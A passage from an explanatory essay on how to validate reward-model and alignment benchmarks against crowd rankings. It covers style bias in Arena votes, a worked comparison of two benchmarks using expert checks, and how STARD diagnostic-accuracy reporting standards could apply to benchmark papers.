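| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained copy scored 1178, so training with some of the reward models had no visible benefit. Of the nine, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B best reproduced the crowd's ranking, but the model trained with it was one of the lowest-scoring. Across the nine, the Arena score after training correlated at 0.71 with the share of votes the reward model matched and at −0.05 with the Spearman figure. The Spearman figure, which benchmark designers usually publish, therefore did not predict success in training. This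 is probably because training requires choosing between similar answers from one model, and errors there matter more than they do in an average over many prompts.

With only nine models, those two correlations are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals run from about 0.08 to 0.93 and from −0.69 to 0.64, so they overlap widely.

The more basic problem is that crowd voters again judged the trained models. A reward model that gives long answers high scores trains a model to write them, and voters who like long answers then prefer that model. This is a fair test if the target is voter preference, but if the target is correctness, it favors reward models that reward what voters like. When the researchers switched to style-controlled scores, the measures based on matching votes predicted the results slightly less well, while those based on known answers predicted them as well as before. The experiment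 would be more informative about correctness if it scored the trained models with an answer key, as Feuer and colleagues did with SOS-Bench.

### Two benchmarks go through the procedure

In the earlier example with loadings, benchmark 1 measured quality better, while benchmark 2 also rewarded style and so agreed more with the crowd. If the target is what voters like, the first step already shows that benchmark 2 is better, and no further test is needed. Suppose instead that the target is quality without style.

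To include the expert check, we need the share of pairs that two measures order the same way, as well as their correlation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of *r* gives a share of ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. We also assume that the loadings apply to single answers and that the experts make no errors.

| Check | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the crowd | 0.72 | 0.86 | Benchmark 2 |
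| Correlation with a pure measure of style | 0 | 0.60 | Benchmark 1 |
| Change in score when an answer gains one standard deviation of style | None | +0.6 standard deviations | Benchmark 1 |
| Accuracy according to experts | 86% | 75% | Benchmark 1 |
| Disagreements with the crowd in which the benchmark is right | 63% | 36% | Benchmark 1 |
| The same disagreements, settled by a fair umpire that is right 70% of the time | 55% | 44% | Benchmark 1 |

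The correlation with style is only a warning, and rewriting gives stronger evidence. The last three rows depend on who judges. Experts who share the crowd's taste for style would choose benchmark 2.

Designers who can't afford experts can still recalculate accuracy under different assumptions. Suppose they assume the crowd is right on 80% of pairs. Benchmark 1 agrees with the crowd on 76% of pairs and benchmark 2 on 83%. They still don't know how many of the crowd's mistakes each benchmark repeats.

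| Crowd mistakes repeated | Benchmark 1's accuracy | Benchmark 2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 76% | 83% |
| 70% | 68% | 75% |

Benchmark 2 looks 7 points better in every row, but comparing within a row assumes that both benchmarks repeat the same share of the reference's mistakes. In this example, benchmark 1 repeats about 25% of them and benchmark 2 about 70%. Benchmark 1 is more accurate whenever benchmark 2's share is at least 18 percentage points higher, as it is here. If a paper reported this threshold, readers would know what they must believe to accept its conclusion.

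### What medical reporting standards would require

Medical researchers use a checklist called STARD to report studies of test accuracy. More than 300 journals endorse it, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the checklist's 30 items, and the table translates the most relevant ones for alignment benchmarks.

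| STARD asks for | A benchmark paper would report |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the test | Whether it is for comparing versions of one model or for ranking all leading models |
| Reason for choosing the reference | Why crowd votes represent the target, and the date and version of the ranking |
| How participants were selected | Whether the models were a random sample or the ones with scores available |
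| Which cutoffs were fixed in advance | Which settings the designers chose after seeing the correlation |
| Who could see which results | Whether the designers knew the crowd ranking, and whether the experts knew the judge's verdicts |
| Handling of unclear results | How ties and unreadable verdicts counted |
| Planned sample size | How many models and prompts, and why |
| Cross-tabulation of results | How often the judge and the crowd chose each answer, including ties |
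| Precision | Confidence intervals for agreement and for differences between benchmarks |
| Registration and funding | Where to find the original plan, and any ties to model developers |

WildBench would have to label its rule for narrow wins as exploratory, because it chose the version that correlated best with Arena. The paper discloses this, but a reader who sees only the headline correlation wouldn't know. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about half of the papers discussed validity and few used statistical tests. It offers a checklist for designers to publish as an appendix.

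*Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) presents STARD-BLCM, an extension of STARD. The extension requires researchers to define what the latent class means, describe the model's assumptions, justify their priors and show how the results change with other priors. The paper cites an analysis in which 28% of latent class studies reported no evidence of checks on the model's assumptions or fit.

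*Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of *Coxiella* infection in cattle and buffaloes, follows the guideline. It defines an infected animal as one in which the bacterium has at some time persisted long enough to produce a detectable immune response, so an animal that has recovered still counts as infected. A benchmark paper would need an equally specific definition, such as "an answer is good if a pharmacist who checks every claim would give it to a patient". *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* shows how to report the assumptions about shared errors. It first fits a model with independent errors, then adds models in which particular pairs of tests can err together.

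A checklist doesn't fix the problems it reveals. After the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, studies reported an average of only 1.4 more of its items than before. The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* page warns that reporting guidelines can't show whether a study is well designed. A benchmark paper could report every item and still use a reference with the same bias as the benchmark's judge.
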